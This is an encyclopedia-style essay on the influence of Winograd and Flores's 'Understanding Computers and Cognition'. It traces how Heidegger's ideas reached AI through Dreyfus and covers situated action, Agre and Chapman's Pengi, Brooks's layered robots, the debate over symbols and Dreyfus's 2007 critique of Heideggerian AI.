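# The influence of Winograd and Flores's "Understanding Computers and Cognition" on situated, embodied and Heideggerian AI and on design

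## What the book argued and how Heidegger's ideas reached computer scientists

*Understanding Computers and Cognition: A New Foundation for Design* is a 1986 book by Terry Winograd, an American computer scientist, and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister. Drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), they argued that artificial intelligence rested on a mistaken picture of human thought. They wanted designers to build tools for people who work and talk together instead of trying to build thinking machines. Winograd and Flores (1986) introduced the book as "a book about the design of computer technology", though it ranges from the nature of human existence to office automation.

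Later readers connected the book with a new style of robotics, with "Heideggerian AI", and with human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design them for that use. Whether the book caused any of these developments must be judged case by case. Its effect is harder to isolate because the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had been criticizing AI for two decades, had already brought Heidegger's ideas to computer scientists.

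### AI and its critic before 1986

Winograd made his name with SHRDLU, a program he wrote at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory between 1968 and 1970. Users conversed with it by teletype about a simulated table of colored blocks, pyramids and boxes. A user could tell it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, and the program would work out that the "it" to be put into the box was the taller block. SHRDLU held a complete internal description of its table. Such a description is a representation, which is something inside a system that stands for a state of the world and that the system uses in place of the world itself. SHRDLU belonged to symbolic AI, which stores facts as symbols and reasons over them by explicit rules.

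Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s when his students told him that the AI Laboratory was making his theories of knowledge obsolete. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, recounts what followed. The RAND Corporation hired Dreyfus to assess its AI research, and in 1965 it released his hostile report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", over the objections of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose work he had assessed. His book *What Computers Can't Do* came out in 1972. Brey finds three assumptions that Dreyfus attributed to symbolic AI and rejected:

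- psychological: human intelligence consists in manipulating symbols by formal rules;
- epistemological: people can express everything they know in rules or definitions that hold regardless of context;
- ontological: the knowable world consists of determinate elements, each independent of the others.

Symbolic AI could still work if the psychological assumption were false. If someone could write down all human knowledge as rules, a computer could reproduce intelligent behavior even though brains work differently. So Dreyfus also had to attack the epistemological assumption, drawing on Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Ludwig Wittgenstein. He argued that people deal with the world mainly by skill and intuition, and impose formal structure on it afterwards.

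SHRDLU was one of Dreyfus's targets. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the MIT laboratory, regarded the program's simulated table as one "micro-world" among many that a big enough computer could eventually master. Dreyfus answered that AI programs could not follow simple children's stories, because nobody knew how to give them the common sense of a four-year-old. Papert responded in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing him of believing that no algorithm could work because he could not imagine how one might.

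### How Winograd changed his mind

Winograd moved to Stanford in 1973 and worked on a language for representing knowledge. The work went badly, partly because the computers available were too weak. In 1976 he met Flores. According to strategy+business's *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (2017), Flores had served in Salvador Allende's government, spent three years in prison after the 1973 coup, and read philosophy there in books that friends and family smuggled in. One of the smugglers was the biologist Humberto Maturana, whose ideas would fill a good part of *Understanding Computers and Cognition*.

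The Chilean government would release Flores only if he had a job abroad, so two Stanford professors found him one in the computer science department. Winograd worked in the same department but had never heard of Flores until another Chilean scientist, Francisco Varela, mentioned that he was there, as Winograd recalls in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002). Flores gave Winograd a book on the philosophy of science, they talked about it, and they decided to write a paper, which grew into a monograph and then a book. Winograd later sat on Flores's doctoral committee at Berkeley, but he said that Flores was always clearly the one leading.

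Winograd and Flores also went to informal lunches at Berkeley led by Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle. In a foreword written in 2000, which Vendelø quotes, Winograd named his conversations with Dreyfus as an influence on his "complete shift of research direction" away from AI. Winograd credits both Flores and Dreyfus, and his recollections don't clearly separate their influence. Flores drew him into the philosophy and wrote the book with him, and Dreyfus had already applied Heidegger's ideas to the kind of program that Winograd wrote.

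### The basic concepts

In the book, Winograd and Flores took their account of everyday action from Heidegger and their biology of cognition from Maturana. Their third source was the theory of speech acts, which J. L. Austin began and Searle developed. It starts from the observation that people often do something by speaking, such as making a request or a promise. They used these three sources to argue against what they called the rationalistic tradition, the view that thinking is the manipulation of inner representations of an objective world.

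In O'Malley's (1988) summary in *Book Reviews*, Winograd and Flores argue that a carpenter's ability to hammer comes from familiarity with hammering, not from knowledge of a hammer. They deny that, when hammering goes well, she computes what to do from an inner model of the hammer, the nail and the board, as the rationalistic view holds. The hammer is ready-to-hand, Heidegger's term for how people encounter equipment in skilled use, with their attention on the task, such as building a shelf.

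Her situation also shows what Heidegger called thrownness. She finds herself already in the middle of the job, with the board starting to slip, and she has to act before she can survey her options. (Stopping to think is also an act, and the board goes on slipping while she does it.)

When the head of the hammer works loose, the person using it experiences a breakdown, an interruption of smooth activity that makes a tool or an assumption noticeable. The hammer becomes present-at-hand, which means she looks at it as an object with properties, such as a cracked handle and a wobbling head. She may well now reason about it much as the rationalistic tradition describes. Winograd and Flores accept that people form representations, but they argue that this happens when activity is interrupted and that representations are not the foundation of action. They also see breakdowns as more than failures,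 because breakdowns reveal "the nature of our practices and equipment".

All of this is a description of experience rather than an experimental result, and how convincing it is depends on whether readers recognize their own activity in it.

### From understanding to design

Winograd and Flores begin with the relation between a person and the world. Following Heidegger, they deny that the primary reality is either the objective physical world or a person's private thoughts and feelings. They hold that interpreter and interpreted do not exist independently. People always examine a belief against a background of other beliefs that they are not examining. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer had called these background beliefs prejudices and considered them conditions of having any experience at all. Winograd and Flores conclude, "Our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit,"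 and most of what they go on to say about computers depends on this claim.

Winograd and Flores draw a similar conclusion from Maturana's biology. A change in the environment can trigger a change in an animal's nervous system, but the activity of the whole nervous system shapes the result, so the new state is not a map of whatever triggered it. An animal fits its surroundings because of a long history of interaction with them, which Maturana called structural coupling. On this account, learning changes how the animal will act under recurring conditions, rather than storing representations of the world.

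In one of the book's examples about language, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. Answering "yes" because there is moisture in the cells of the vegetables would be literally true but useless to someone who is thirsty. The question's meaning depends on a background that neither speaker states. Winograd and Flores think that conversation works without an objective criterion of meaning because misunderstandings are infrequent and because speaker and listener are both committed to talking them through when they happen.

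Winograd and Flores argue that a computer program has only as much background as its programmers have articulated, and that they can never finish articulating it. They therefore conclude that programs do not understand, and also that "one cannot construct machines that either exhibit or successfully model intelligent behavior". strategy+business describes that sentence as heresy in certain circles when it appeared.

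The book's proposal about design follows from considering the user. A program that only partly imitates human abilities will fail at points its user cannot predict or understand. A better tool relies on the user's own perception and understanding, and its designers try to anticipate where it will break down. Winograd and Flores apply the same reasoning to managers. They say that the hard part of a manager's work is seeing how the relevant alternatives arise, not picking the best from a list, so software should support the conversations in which those alternatives arise. They tried to build such software with The Coordinator, an office program based on speech acts.

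Winograd and Flores connected AI and design in what they called their central claim, which the blog post *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017) reproduces. They wrote that theories of computing misinterpret human cognition and language, and that computers designed on that basis offer "only impoverished possibilities" for enlarging human understanding. But their negative claim about AI is logically separable from their positive claim about design. Someone who expects thinking machines next year can still agree that a word processor ought to vanish from the writer's attention, so a later designer's use of the word "breakdown" is not evidence that the claim about AI persuaded anyone. It is also possible to accept the whole case against symbolic AI and try to build another kind, as the philosopher Beth Preston urged in 1989 when she read Dreyfus's critique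 as the sketch of an alternative approach to intelligent behavior.

The claim about design was also the less finished of the two. Winograd told Vendelø that the book ends with "a kind of open promissory note", meaning that the theory should guide the design of systems but somebody still had to show how. For about five years he had no label for his work, since he had left AI without becoming a philosopher. He settled on human-computer interaction partly because graduate students in a computer science department needed something concrete to do.

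### The first reviews and the main objection

John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, responded quickly with a note in April 1986, *Winograd's vagueness* (McCarthy, 1986). He complained that he would gladly defend the rationalistic orientation if Winograd had bothered to present some of the attack on it. He liked the examples, including the water in the refrigerator and the hammering, and admitted that they raised problems for AI's existing formalisms. He thought the remedy was better formalisms: more elaborate versions of non-monotonic reasoning (logic in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion) and perhaps a formal theory of contexts.

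In 1987 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a group of reviews of the book, including seven pages by Stefik and Bobrow (1987) and six by Suchman (1987), an anthropologist. Bobrow had worked in Winograd's old field himself, doing a language project at the MIT laboratory before Winograd arrived. Clancey (1986), an AI researcher, had already reviewed the book in a Stanford report subtitled "a favorable interpretation".

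Winograd and Flores replied to their reviewers in twelve pages. This summary of the reply relies on the reading notes *On understanding computers and cognition*, which a language model helped to prepare and which may contain errors. Winograd and Flores took the sharp differences among the reviews as an illustration of their theory that words do not carry information from one head to another, since each reader had understood the book from a different background. They also quoted with approval Clancey's remark that the book was "anti-illusion, not anti-technology". I'd be wary of the first argument if it counts every hostile reading as support for the theory, because then no reading could count against it.

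McCarthy's complaint deserves a better answer than that, because the argument does have a gap. If nobody can write down the whole of the human background, then nobody can give it to a machine by writing it down, but it doesn't follow that no machine can have one. O'Malley found a related ambiguity, since she could not tell whether Winograd and Flores meant their thesis about implicit beliefs as a logical claim or as a weaker, practical one. She also thought they had made a straw man of AI's theory of meaning, because language must refer to the world somehow, even if naive accounts of reference are wrong.

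The best reply Winograd and Flores can make is that the background consists of practices, not beliefs, so neither a longer list of beliefs nor a cleverer logic for handling them gets any closer to it. This is a serious answer to McCarthy, who was proposing such a logic, but it does not work against a machine that acquires its background without programmers stating it.

Winograd later more or less conceded this. In his February 2000 interview with Vendelø, he called thinking a purely mechanical process and said he saw no ultimate limit that would rule out a given kind of intelligence. He still rejected the idea that thinking of a dog means activating a computer-like symbol for "dog". He pointed out that dictation programs had become fairly accurate by statistical methods, with no logical understanding of the speech. His remaining objection is much narrower than the sentence of 1986. The book's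 practical forecast held up worse, since Winograd and Flores saw little future in machine translation, which is now in everyday use.

### Dreyfus as the main channel

Winograd spoke at a Berkeley conference on applying Heidegger in September 1989. The published French translation of his talk, *Heidegger et la conception des systèmes informatiques* (Winograd, 1993), states that the computing community knew Heidegger almost exclusively through Dreyfus's interpretations, which had also deeply influenced Winograd's own work. This is only one participant's testimony, but it is somewhat more credible because Winograd credited Dreyfus even though he had his own book to promote.

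Heidegger's ideas did not reach the book entirely through Dreyfus, even if most of its readers in computing had heard of Heidegger from Dreyfus first. Winograd observed that Flores was not a computer scientist and came to Heidegger from a different direction, and Flores had been reading philosophy in prison before he met the Berkeley group.

Winograd said that computer scientists drew on the first division of *Being and Time* and its practical notions of readiness-to-hand, thrownness and breakdown. They left aside the question of Being and the critique of technological society. They also mixed Heidegger with the later Wittgenstein, the American pragmatists, the psychologist James Gibson and Soviet activity theory, which makes it hard to trace any one idea to any one source. Winograd said the projects he described were fairly isolated and not yet central to how people in the field talked about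 computers.

Winograd expected many working designers to respond that nobody needs Heidegger to come up with such ideas, and he took that response as a validation of Heidegger's analysis. He may have been right, but if designers reached the same ideas independently, their agreement is evidence that the ideas are sound and counts against the view that Heidegger was their source. Winograd's standard for influence was loose enough to include Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who had written that German philosophy did not inspire his work.

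## Machines that act without detailed plans or world models

In the 1980s Brooks and the graduate students Philip Agre and David Chapman worked at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. All three built machines that operated without a full internal description of their surroundings. Preston took their work as proof that a Heideggerian alternative in AI could succeed. Winograd found the location ironic, because the laboratory had been openly hostile to Dreyfus's criticisms for twenty years.

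### Plans and improvisation

In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) traced the view he opposed to a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They held that behavior gets its order from a Plan, which they considered essentially the same thing as a computer program. AI researchers turned this idea into a procedure. A planning program receives descriptions of the situation and a goal, searches its inner model for a series of actions that leads from the situation to the goal, and passes the series to a second program that carries it out.

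Shakey, a mobile robot of the late 1960s, built a model of the world and used it to plan its actions. Its designers noticed that many problems would disappear if the robot made a new plan after every step, but they dismissed the idea as too demanding. In his 1991 paper *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks recalled that Shakey and its successors were excruciatingly slow even in surroundings engineers had prepared for them. Most of the computing time went into perceiving the world and building the model, and rather little into planning.

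Chapman began as a planning researcher. In 1985 he proved that even checking whether a plan is correct is intractable unless one makes assumptions that ordinary life constantly violates, such as that nothing changes by itself. He and Agre at first hoped to use these theorems as a general argument against planning, but they gave that up because the theorems concern worst cases, and nobody expects a person to solve those by planning.

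Agre drew his main argument from watching ordinary activity. He walked from his Boston apartment to the subway on about 400 mornings, and he noticed how little a set of directions for the walk would contain. "Left up the hill" works because a walker at that corner can see only one hill. The directions leave out a detour around a fence and how to cross a street. A person follows them by improvising, using the surroundings to work out what they mean. Agre concluded that people do use plans, but only as one resource among several for deciding what to do now. He theorized that people continually redecide what to do, and that they can do so because most of life is routine.

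At Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who later reviewed Winograd and Flores's book, had made the same point about plans. Her report *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which became a book in 1987, begins with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's comparison of two navigators. The European navigator charts a course and steers by it, while the navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk sets off toward an island and responds to wind and waves as they come.

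Suchman's main case was a photocopier with a computerized help system. Its designers had supplied a plan for each copying job, and the system treated users' actions as steps in that plan. But it could detect only a few things, such as a pressed button, so when users misunderstood an instruction, it often continued without detecting the problem. Suchman called her alternative situated action, the view that people act mainly by responding to the circumstances at hand.

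### One move in Pengi

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays the video game Pengo, in which the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees hunt it. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking a block into it, but the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a block into it.

A conventional program would store a name, such as BEE-34, and a position for every bee and block, and update the positions as things moved. Spector's course notes, *Situated Activity*, give the example of a block numbered 213 with its stored coordinates. Agre and Chapman used deictic representation, which identifies a thing by its current role for the agent. The entity "the-bee-I-am-attacking" is whichever bee the penguin is currently attacking.

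Pengi has a visual system that can place a few markers on objects on the screen and test how they are related, for instance whether the space between two of them is clear. The test results go to a central system made of logic gates, which has no memory and produces the next joystick movement. In the thesis, Agre works through an attack on a bee:

1. Marker 0 settles on the penguin at the start of the game and stays with it.
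2. Marker 2 jumps around among the moving objects near the penguin. When it lands on a bee that is closer than the one under marker 1, marker 1 moves to the closer bee, which becomes the-bee-I-am-attacking.
3. Marker 3 tries out nearby ice blocks. A block will do as a projectile if the path from it to the bee is clear and it is not already sliding. The program rejects it if the bee is nearer to it than the penguin is and is also heading for it, since the bee might kick it first.
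4. The circuits compare the directions between penguin, block and bee. In Agre's example the penguin has to go up until it is level with the block, then right until it is next to it, and then kick.

This looks like a plan with several steps, but nothing in Pengi records which step it has reached. The circuits keep testing the conditions, so the attack stops if the bee moves out of line, and marker 1 moves to another bee if a more dangerous one comes close.

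The difference is clearest in what Agre calls Pengi's best trick. When no block is lined up with a bee, the penguin kicks one block against another so that it stops in line with the bee, then goes around behind it and kicks it again. A planner would make the second kick because it was the next step in its plan, whereas Pengi makes it because a block is lined up with a bee and the path is clear. Pengi would do the same if the block had ended up there by chance.

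Deictic representation also simplifies the machinery. A program that gives each bee a name needs a way to apply what holds for BEE-34 to BEE-35, which Pengi doesn't need because it never distinguishes between them. As a result, it can't follow a particular bee for long, even if that bee is unusually dangerous. Agre answered that human players can hardly do this either, and that in daily life people keep track of look-alike objects by marking them or putting them in a special place.

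Pengi played slightly better than Agre did and sometimes won. But Agre and Chapman had studied the game closely, written the visual routines by hand and decided which tests should take priority. They had therefore done beforehand much of the thinking ahead that a planner would do during play. The program is good evidence that competent play does not require making a plan during the game, but it tells us little about how anyone acquires that competence. Agre wrote that it proved nothing about making breakfast.

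In a later autobiographical chapter, Agre (1997) was more critical of the program. Pengi viewed its world from above, as if from infinitely far away, and had no body to give it a particular location. Anything on the screen might therefore matter at any time, and the program constantly had to work out what to attend to. A person making breakfast, by contrast, has most of the relevant things within reach and can leave the rest behind her. Agre concluded that Pengi was not the clear-cut alternative he and Chapman had hoped for. Winograd had made a related criticism in 1989, pointing out the large difference between Agre's open-ended descriptions of daily life and the game's fixed list of well-defined objects.

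### Brooks's layers

Unlike Pengi, Brooks's robots had physical bodies. His method, behavior-based robotics, divides a robot by activity into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors on its own. Shakey, by contrast, had separate parts for sensing, modeling the world, planning and acting, so it could do nothing until information had passed through all of them in turn.

Agre gives an example with three layers. The lowest makes the robot wander at random without bumping into things. The second makes it investigate interesting objects, and the third makes it explore a territory systematically. The second layer does nothing until a sufficiently interesting object comes into view. Then it overrides one signal in the layer below, replacing the random changes of direction with its own steering. It doesn't need a way to avoid chairs, since the lowest layer still does that.

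Brooks liked to say that the world is its own best model. If someone moves a chair, a robot with a stored map must detect the change and correct the map before it can act safely, while a robot that senses the chair again has nothing to correct. Agre made the same point by asking, "Why maintain a model when you can look and see?" But looking only works for things within range of the sensors.

Herbert, a robot that Brooks built with Jonathan Connell and Peter Ning, went around the laboratory's offices collecting empty soda cans. The part that found a can drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. Separate circuits monitored the wheels and started the arm reaching when the wheels stopped. The hand closed when something interrupted a light beam between its fingers. Each action produced a change that triggered the next, with no central program tracking the sequence. Ian Horswill,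 in the same group, watched kittens chasing things and then built a robot that chased objects indoors. It needed only a few simple visual computations, because each had to work only at a particular stage of the chase.

In his 1991 article "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?", the philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh, who had commented on a draft by Chapman and Agre in 1986, asked how far this approach could go. He granted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no concepts, provided that a creature's senses pick up the right features of its surroundings. But he argued that some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or become much easier with them. Herbert could take a can off a desk without any concept of a can, but it is much harder to see how such a robot could save the can for a recycling drive next month, when nothing it can sense today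 relates to the drive.

Part of the disagreement came from the title of an earlier paper by Brooks, "Intelligence Without Representation", which seemed to rule out all inner models. Brooks protested that he had rejected traditional symbolic representations but had always allowed partial, task-specific models. In "Intelligence Without Reason", he calls only complete models unnecessary, and says they are impossible to obtain anyway. This makes his position more reasonable but doesn't settle Kirsh's question, because a partial model of a hallway is still much less than a concept.

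Engineers now seldom wire up a robot's behaviors by hand. Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google DeepMind announced in September 2025, uses two large neural networks. One reasons about the task and writes a multi-step plan in ordinary language, and the other turns camera images and instructions into movements. Planning has come back, but the plan is more like Agre's directions to the subway than Shakey's program, because the second network has to use the camera images to work out how to carry out each step.

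### The dispute over symbols

In 1993 Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued in the journal *Cognitive Science* that Pengi and Brooks's robots were symbolic systems. They defined a symbol as any pattern that denotes something, whether or not it looks like a word or a formula. By that definition, "the-bee-I-am-attacking" is a symbol for a bee, and a robot that turns sensor readings into internal signals and acts on them is processing symbols. They concluded that situated action was compatible with symbolic AI and not a replacement for it.

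Agre had already encountered versions of this argument. In his thesis, he responds to the suggestion that Pengi's entities are really variables by saying that this uses the word "so broadly as to border on uselessness". A variable connects its name to its current value, both of which are inside the machine, while Pengi's markers connect the machine to an object it is looking at.

William Clancey, who had reviewed Winograd and Flores's book favorably in 1986, replied to Vera and Simon in the same issue. He objected that they used the word "symbol" for two different things. People make symbols, such as maps and written plans, that they can look at, interpret and argue about. The brain processes that coordinate seeing and moving are not texts of this sort, even if a scientist can describe them with symbols. Clancey thought Vera and Simon had confused the description with the mechanism.

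Vera and Simon were right that Pengi contains representations. Its markers stand for things and guide what it does next, and Agre and Chapman themselves called their invention deictic *representation*. But Vera and Simon's definition is so broad that the claim that intelligence depends on symbols rules out very little. Shakey searched a stored model for a plan and Pengi did not, which is an important design difference whatever one calls their internal signals.

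### Who influenced whom

Agre recalls that his dissent began when he spent a couple of years recording small episodes from his daily life in notebooks, such as silverware slipping into the garbage disposal while he washed the dishes, and found that AI's concepts did not fit them. He needed words for what he was noticing, so he sought out people who said they could explain what was wrong with AI, among them Dreyfus and Suchman. They got him to read Heidegger's *Being and Time* and the work of Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who studied how people maintain social order in everyday dealings. At first he found both impenetrable because he was trying to read them as specifications for a machine.

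In this account, Agre treats Winograd as a fellow dissident, listing him with Dreyfus, Suchman, Clancey and others who criticized the field, and adds that they never tried to form a school. Agre and Winograd also argued in print about how new each other's designs were. Agre does not credit Winograd with leading him to Heidegger.

The citations from the time are consistent with this. The bibliography of Agre's thesis includes Dreyfus, Heidegger, Garfinkel and Suchman, but nothing by Winograd. The omission is probably meaningful because Agre cited very freely, including the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, a best seller on the psychology of games and a Zen parable, though people do absorb books that they never cite.

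Chapman and Agre's 1986 paper "Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity" doesn't cite the book either, although parts of it read like a summary of the book's basic concepts. Chapman and Agre describe an experienced driver who does not have to think about driving, and argue that abstract thought becomes necessary only in a breakdown. In notes to the online version at Meaningness, Chapman identifies the source as Dreyfus's unpublished commentary on *Being and Time*. He and Agre had a photocopy of it, and he calls it "the single biggest influence on our work". Dreyfus wrote them a kind letter explaining that practically everything in the paper was wrong, and Chapman came to agree some years later.

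Dreyfus later traced Pengi's Heideggerian form to a talk he gave at MIT in March 1986 on why AI researchers should study *Being and Time*. The talk may well have affected how Agre and Chapman described the program, which they published the following year. It can't have started their work, though, because Agre had written two papers on everyday routines by May 1985. In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), Chapman also writes that he and several others independently realized in 1985 that activity does not have to depend on plans. These dates make Winograd and Flores an unlikely starting point too, since their book came out in 1986. A draft could have circulated earlier, but Agre and Chapman credit Dreyfus, whose manuscript they had.

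The case for influence is weaker still for Brooks. Winograd quotes him denying it and adding that his work rests purely on engineering considerations. The journal article that set out his layered control system appeared in April 1986, a month after Dreyfus's talk, so he must have worked out the design before the talk. Brooks dates the new thinking about robots to around 1984.

Winograd doubted Brooks's denial. He thought Brooks had probably never read Heidegger, but pointed out that nearly every serious critique of AI had cited Heidegger for twenty years. He also thought Brooks's warnings about micro-worlds echoed Dreyfus's arguments. This shows that Brooks could have picked up Heideggerian ideas without knowing their source, but not that he did. By this standard, almost nobody who worked in AI after Dreyfus could have reached a similar view independently.

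A later route from Heidegger to Brooks, through Agre, is more definite. Brooks served on Agre's thesis committee and commented on drafts. His 1991 list of the key realizations behind the new robotics began with Agre and Chapman's point that most of what people do is routine activity, not problem-solving. Some of Heidegger's ideas may therefore have entered Brooks's later explanations of his work, after the first robots were already running. Chapman and Agre had written in 1986 that many researchers were arriving at the same view from unrelated problems, including programming a mobile robot and studying how people use machines.

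The Pengi paper became widely cited, partly, Agre suggested, because it coincided with a shift in American military strategy toward autonomous battlefield robots under the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative. Military funders and AI researchers soon agreed that they needed "autonomous agents" and "reactive planning", with little participation from Agre or Chapman. Agre wondered whether changes in military thinking had influenced the two of them without their noticing, but wrote that he had no way to know.

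## Dreyfus's 2007 essay and the problem of relevance

Two decades after his talk at MIT, Dreyfus (2007) judged in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that the machines built by Brooks and Agre had failed. He classed both men's work as Heideggerian AI, meaning AI research said to put Heidegger's account of everyday skilled activity into practice, but thought neither had followed Heidegger far enough. The essay began as a prize lecture in 2006. A short version appeared in *Philosophical Psychology* as a review of a book by the philosopher Michael Wheeler, and longer versions in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and in an edited volume.

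In the short version of the essay, Dreyfus cites Winograd only for his 1989 remark on the irony of MIT becoming a cradle of Heideggerian AI, and never discusses *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. The debate that followed was about Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger, not the book, though the book shared much of that reading.

### The argument

Dreyfus's argument has five steps:

1. To act well, a person or machine must respond to what matters in the present situation, and what matters keeps changing.
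2. A machine that picks out what matters from stored representations needs a rule for picking, then another rule for telling when that rule applies, and so on without end.
3. Brooks and Agre avoided this regress only by fixing in advance what could matter to their machines.
4. People and animals avoid it because their skills let them respond to what matters directly, without selecting anything from a store.
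5. What matters to people depends on their bodies, needs and culture, so a machine would need a detailed model of all these to act intelligently in the human world.

He concluded that computers containing such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

The regress comes from the frame problem, which is how a system determines which of its stored facts a change affects. When someone carries a cup of tea into another room, the tea moves too but the walls keep their color, and a program has to get both right without checking every fact it holds. Researchers who described actions in formal logic first ran into this problem. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, notes that their version has a solution. Dreyfus treated it as one form of the wider problem of knowing what is relevant, which he considered unsolved.

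Minsky had proposed giving programs "frames", which list the facts that normally matter in a typical situation such as a birthday party. Dreyfus objected that the program must first recognize that it is at a birthday party, which would require another frame. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes an older example from Dreyfus about vision. To take two dots in a picture for eyes, a program must already have recognized a face. To recognize the face, it must distinguish hair and outline from shadows, which depends on knowing that this is the kind of scene where faces appear. It must also recognize the scene from its features.

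This is a good argument against a system that consults an explicit rule at every level. But the regress stops once some part of the system responds correctly without consulting another rule, because of how evolution, training or an engineer shaped it. Dreyfus's own solution relies on this, so the dispute is about which mechanisms can stop the regress.

### What Brooks and Agre left out

Dreyfus called Brooks's robots an important advance because they used no internal models. But he compared them to ants, since they responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, and Brooks had put off the question of how they might learn. Brooks wrote in 2002 that Dreyfus had been right about many issues, including how closely the way people operate in the world is tied to having a body, though he was not naming Dreyfus as a source when he wrote this.

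In the 1990s Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to build Cog, a humanoid robot meant to speak, protect itself and handle objects guided by sight. According to Dreyfus, it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had lacked graduate students and that progress had been slower than expected. Dreyfus replied that students would not have left a project that was making progress. This argument is weak, because students also leave when they graduate or the money runs out. His better point was that nobody had shown that insect-like robots were a step toward human intelligence. His brother had once compared this kind of claim to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.

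Dreyfus was kinder to Agre. In 1986 Dreyfus had thought of the ready-to-hand as a class of things, equipment. He now thought Agre had understood Heidegger better than he had, because Pengi responds to roles rather than kinds of object. Someone walking out of a room normally experiences a way out, rather than a door and then its function. But Pengi's roles and responses were fixed, so it could not improve by playing. Dreyfus called the approach a dead end, though he noted that Agre never claimed to be on the way to building a human being.

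### The classroom and the racetrack

Dreyfus took his alternative from Merleau-Ponty, who held that experience changes how the world looks to a person. Once someone has learned her way around a city, the streets themselves look to her like ways to get somewhere, rather than looking the same as before with a map added. Merleau-Ponty called this feedback between a person and what she perceives the intentional arc.

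Dreyfus's example is a classroom. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners and the marks on the desks but attends to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. She never has to work out that writing on the board doesn't affect the windows, even if she writes "open windows". Because of her past experience, what matters in the room already stands out to her, so she doesn't have to search for it.

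Dreyfus's racetrack example is harder. A person placing a bet can usually get by with the horse's age, jockey, past performance and competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either could decide the race. Experienced handicappers can see that such facts matter when they come across them. Dreyfus admitted that this ability seems magical, since anything might turn out to be relevant to anything else, but he claimed that it is no longer a mystery once we see people as skilled copers whose experience has shaped what stands out to them.

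The classroom account doesn't cover a handicapper who has never met a horse with an allergy. Dreyfus says there that we respond to a change only if it has turned out to be significant in the past, and she has no such experience. She presumably reasons that allergies affect breathing and that horses need to breathe to run. That looks a lot like applying stored knowledge to a new case, which is the ability Dreyfus was supposed to be explaining.

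### Freeman's rabbits

Dreyfus also needed to explain how a brain, which receives only physical energy, could respond directly to significance. He turned to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had spent years studying the brains of alert, moving rabbits. Freeman measured electrical activity in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. He found that every neuron in the bulb takes part in every perception of a smell, so the information lies in a pattern across the whole bulb rather than in a few specialized cells. He also found that when a rabbit learned to respond to a new odor, its patterns for all the other odors changed.

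In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. Connections between neurons that fired together then grow stronger, depending on how well the food satisfied the rabbit's need. When the rabbit is hungry again and meets a similar smell, activity in its olfactory bulb settles into a stable pattern, as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Freeman calls the stable pattern an attractor, and the set of states that lead to it a basin of attraction. The rabbit acquires a basin for each class of smell it learns.

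Dreyfus illustrates this with a rabbit smelling a carrot. The smell shifts the olfactory bulb into a pattern that readies the rabbit to eat, and then plays no further part. The brain does not build a description of the carrot and infer what to do with it. If the rabbit can't get at the carrot to eat it, the brain switches to another attractor, and the rabbit may drag the carrot away instead.

Dreyfus thought this showed significance without representation, for two reasons. First, the pattern depends on what the smell has come to mean to the rabbit, not on the smell alone. Second, learning changes the whole set of patterns, whereas a conventional computer memory keeps each item at its own address and doesn't change old items when new ones are added. If the brain has no separate items to look up, it needs no rule for choosing among them. He also conjectured that people can shift from one context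 to another because the brain responds to the pull of neighboring basins and rebuilds the whole landscape with each shift of attention.

The experiments don't establish most of this. They are evidence that the bulb does not store smells as fixed, separate items, but a representation need not be fixed or separate. If a pattern regularly occurs when there is something to eat and then guides the rabbit's eating, one can reasonably say that it stands for food. Freeman did not claim to know in detail how stronger connections produce attractors. Dreyfus thought the model also needed reinforcement learning, borrowed from AI, to get the rabbit to the carrot. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the difference between predicted and actual reward. Dreyfus himself extended the model from sniffing rabbits to people changing contexts, and he qualified this extension with words like "presumably"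 and "might well".

Dreyfus did not object to Freeman programming his model on a digital computer, and said that time would tell whether such a program could produce intelligent behavior. He was pessimistic because of the last step of the argument, about bodies and needs.

### Wheeler's case for representations

Wheeler's 2005 book had defended a Heideggerian cognitive science that keeps some representations, which he called action-oriented. His example is a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built in 1992 to reach a light without hitting anything. Its main eye, modeled partly on a fly's, detects only motion, so the robot cannot see obstacles when it stands still. Each time it moves, it makes a temporary map of obstacles as directions to avoid, measured from its own position. It then combines this map with the direction of the light to choose a heading. The robot never records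 an object's shape or absolute position. Like Pengi's deictic representations, its maps describe things only by how they relate to what the machine is doing.

Dreyfus responded that a system with many action-oriented representations must still determine which of them is relevant now, so the frame problem returns. He also thought Wheeler had misread Heidegger. On Dreyfus's reading, people do form representations in a breakdown, but they do so against a background familiarity with the world that is not representational at all.

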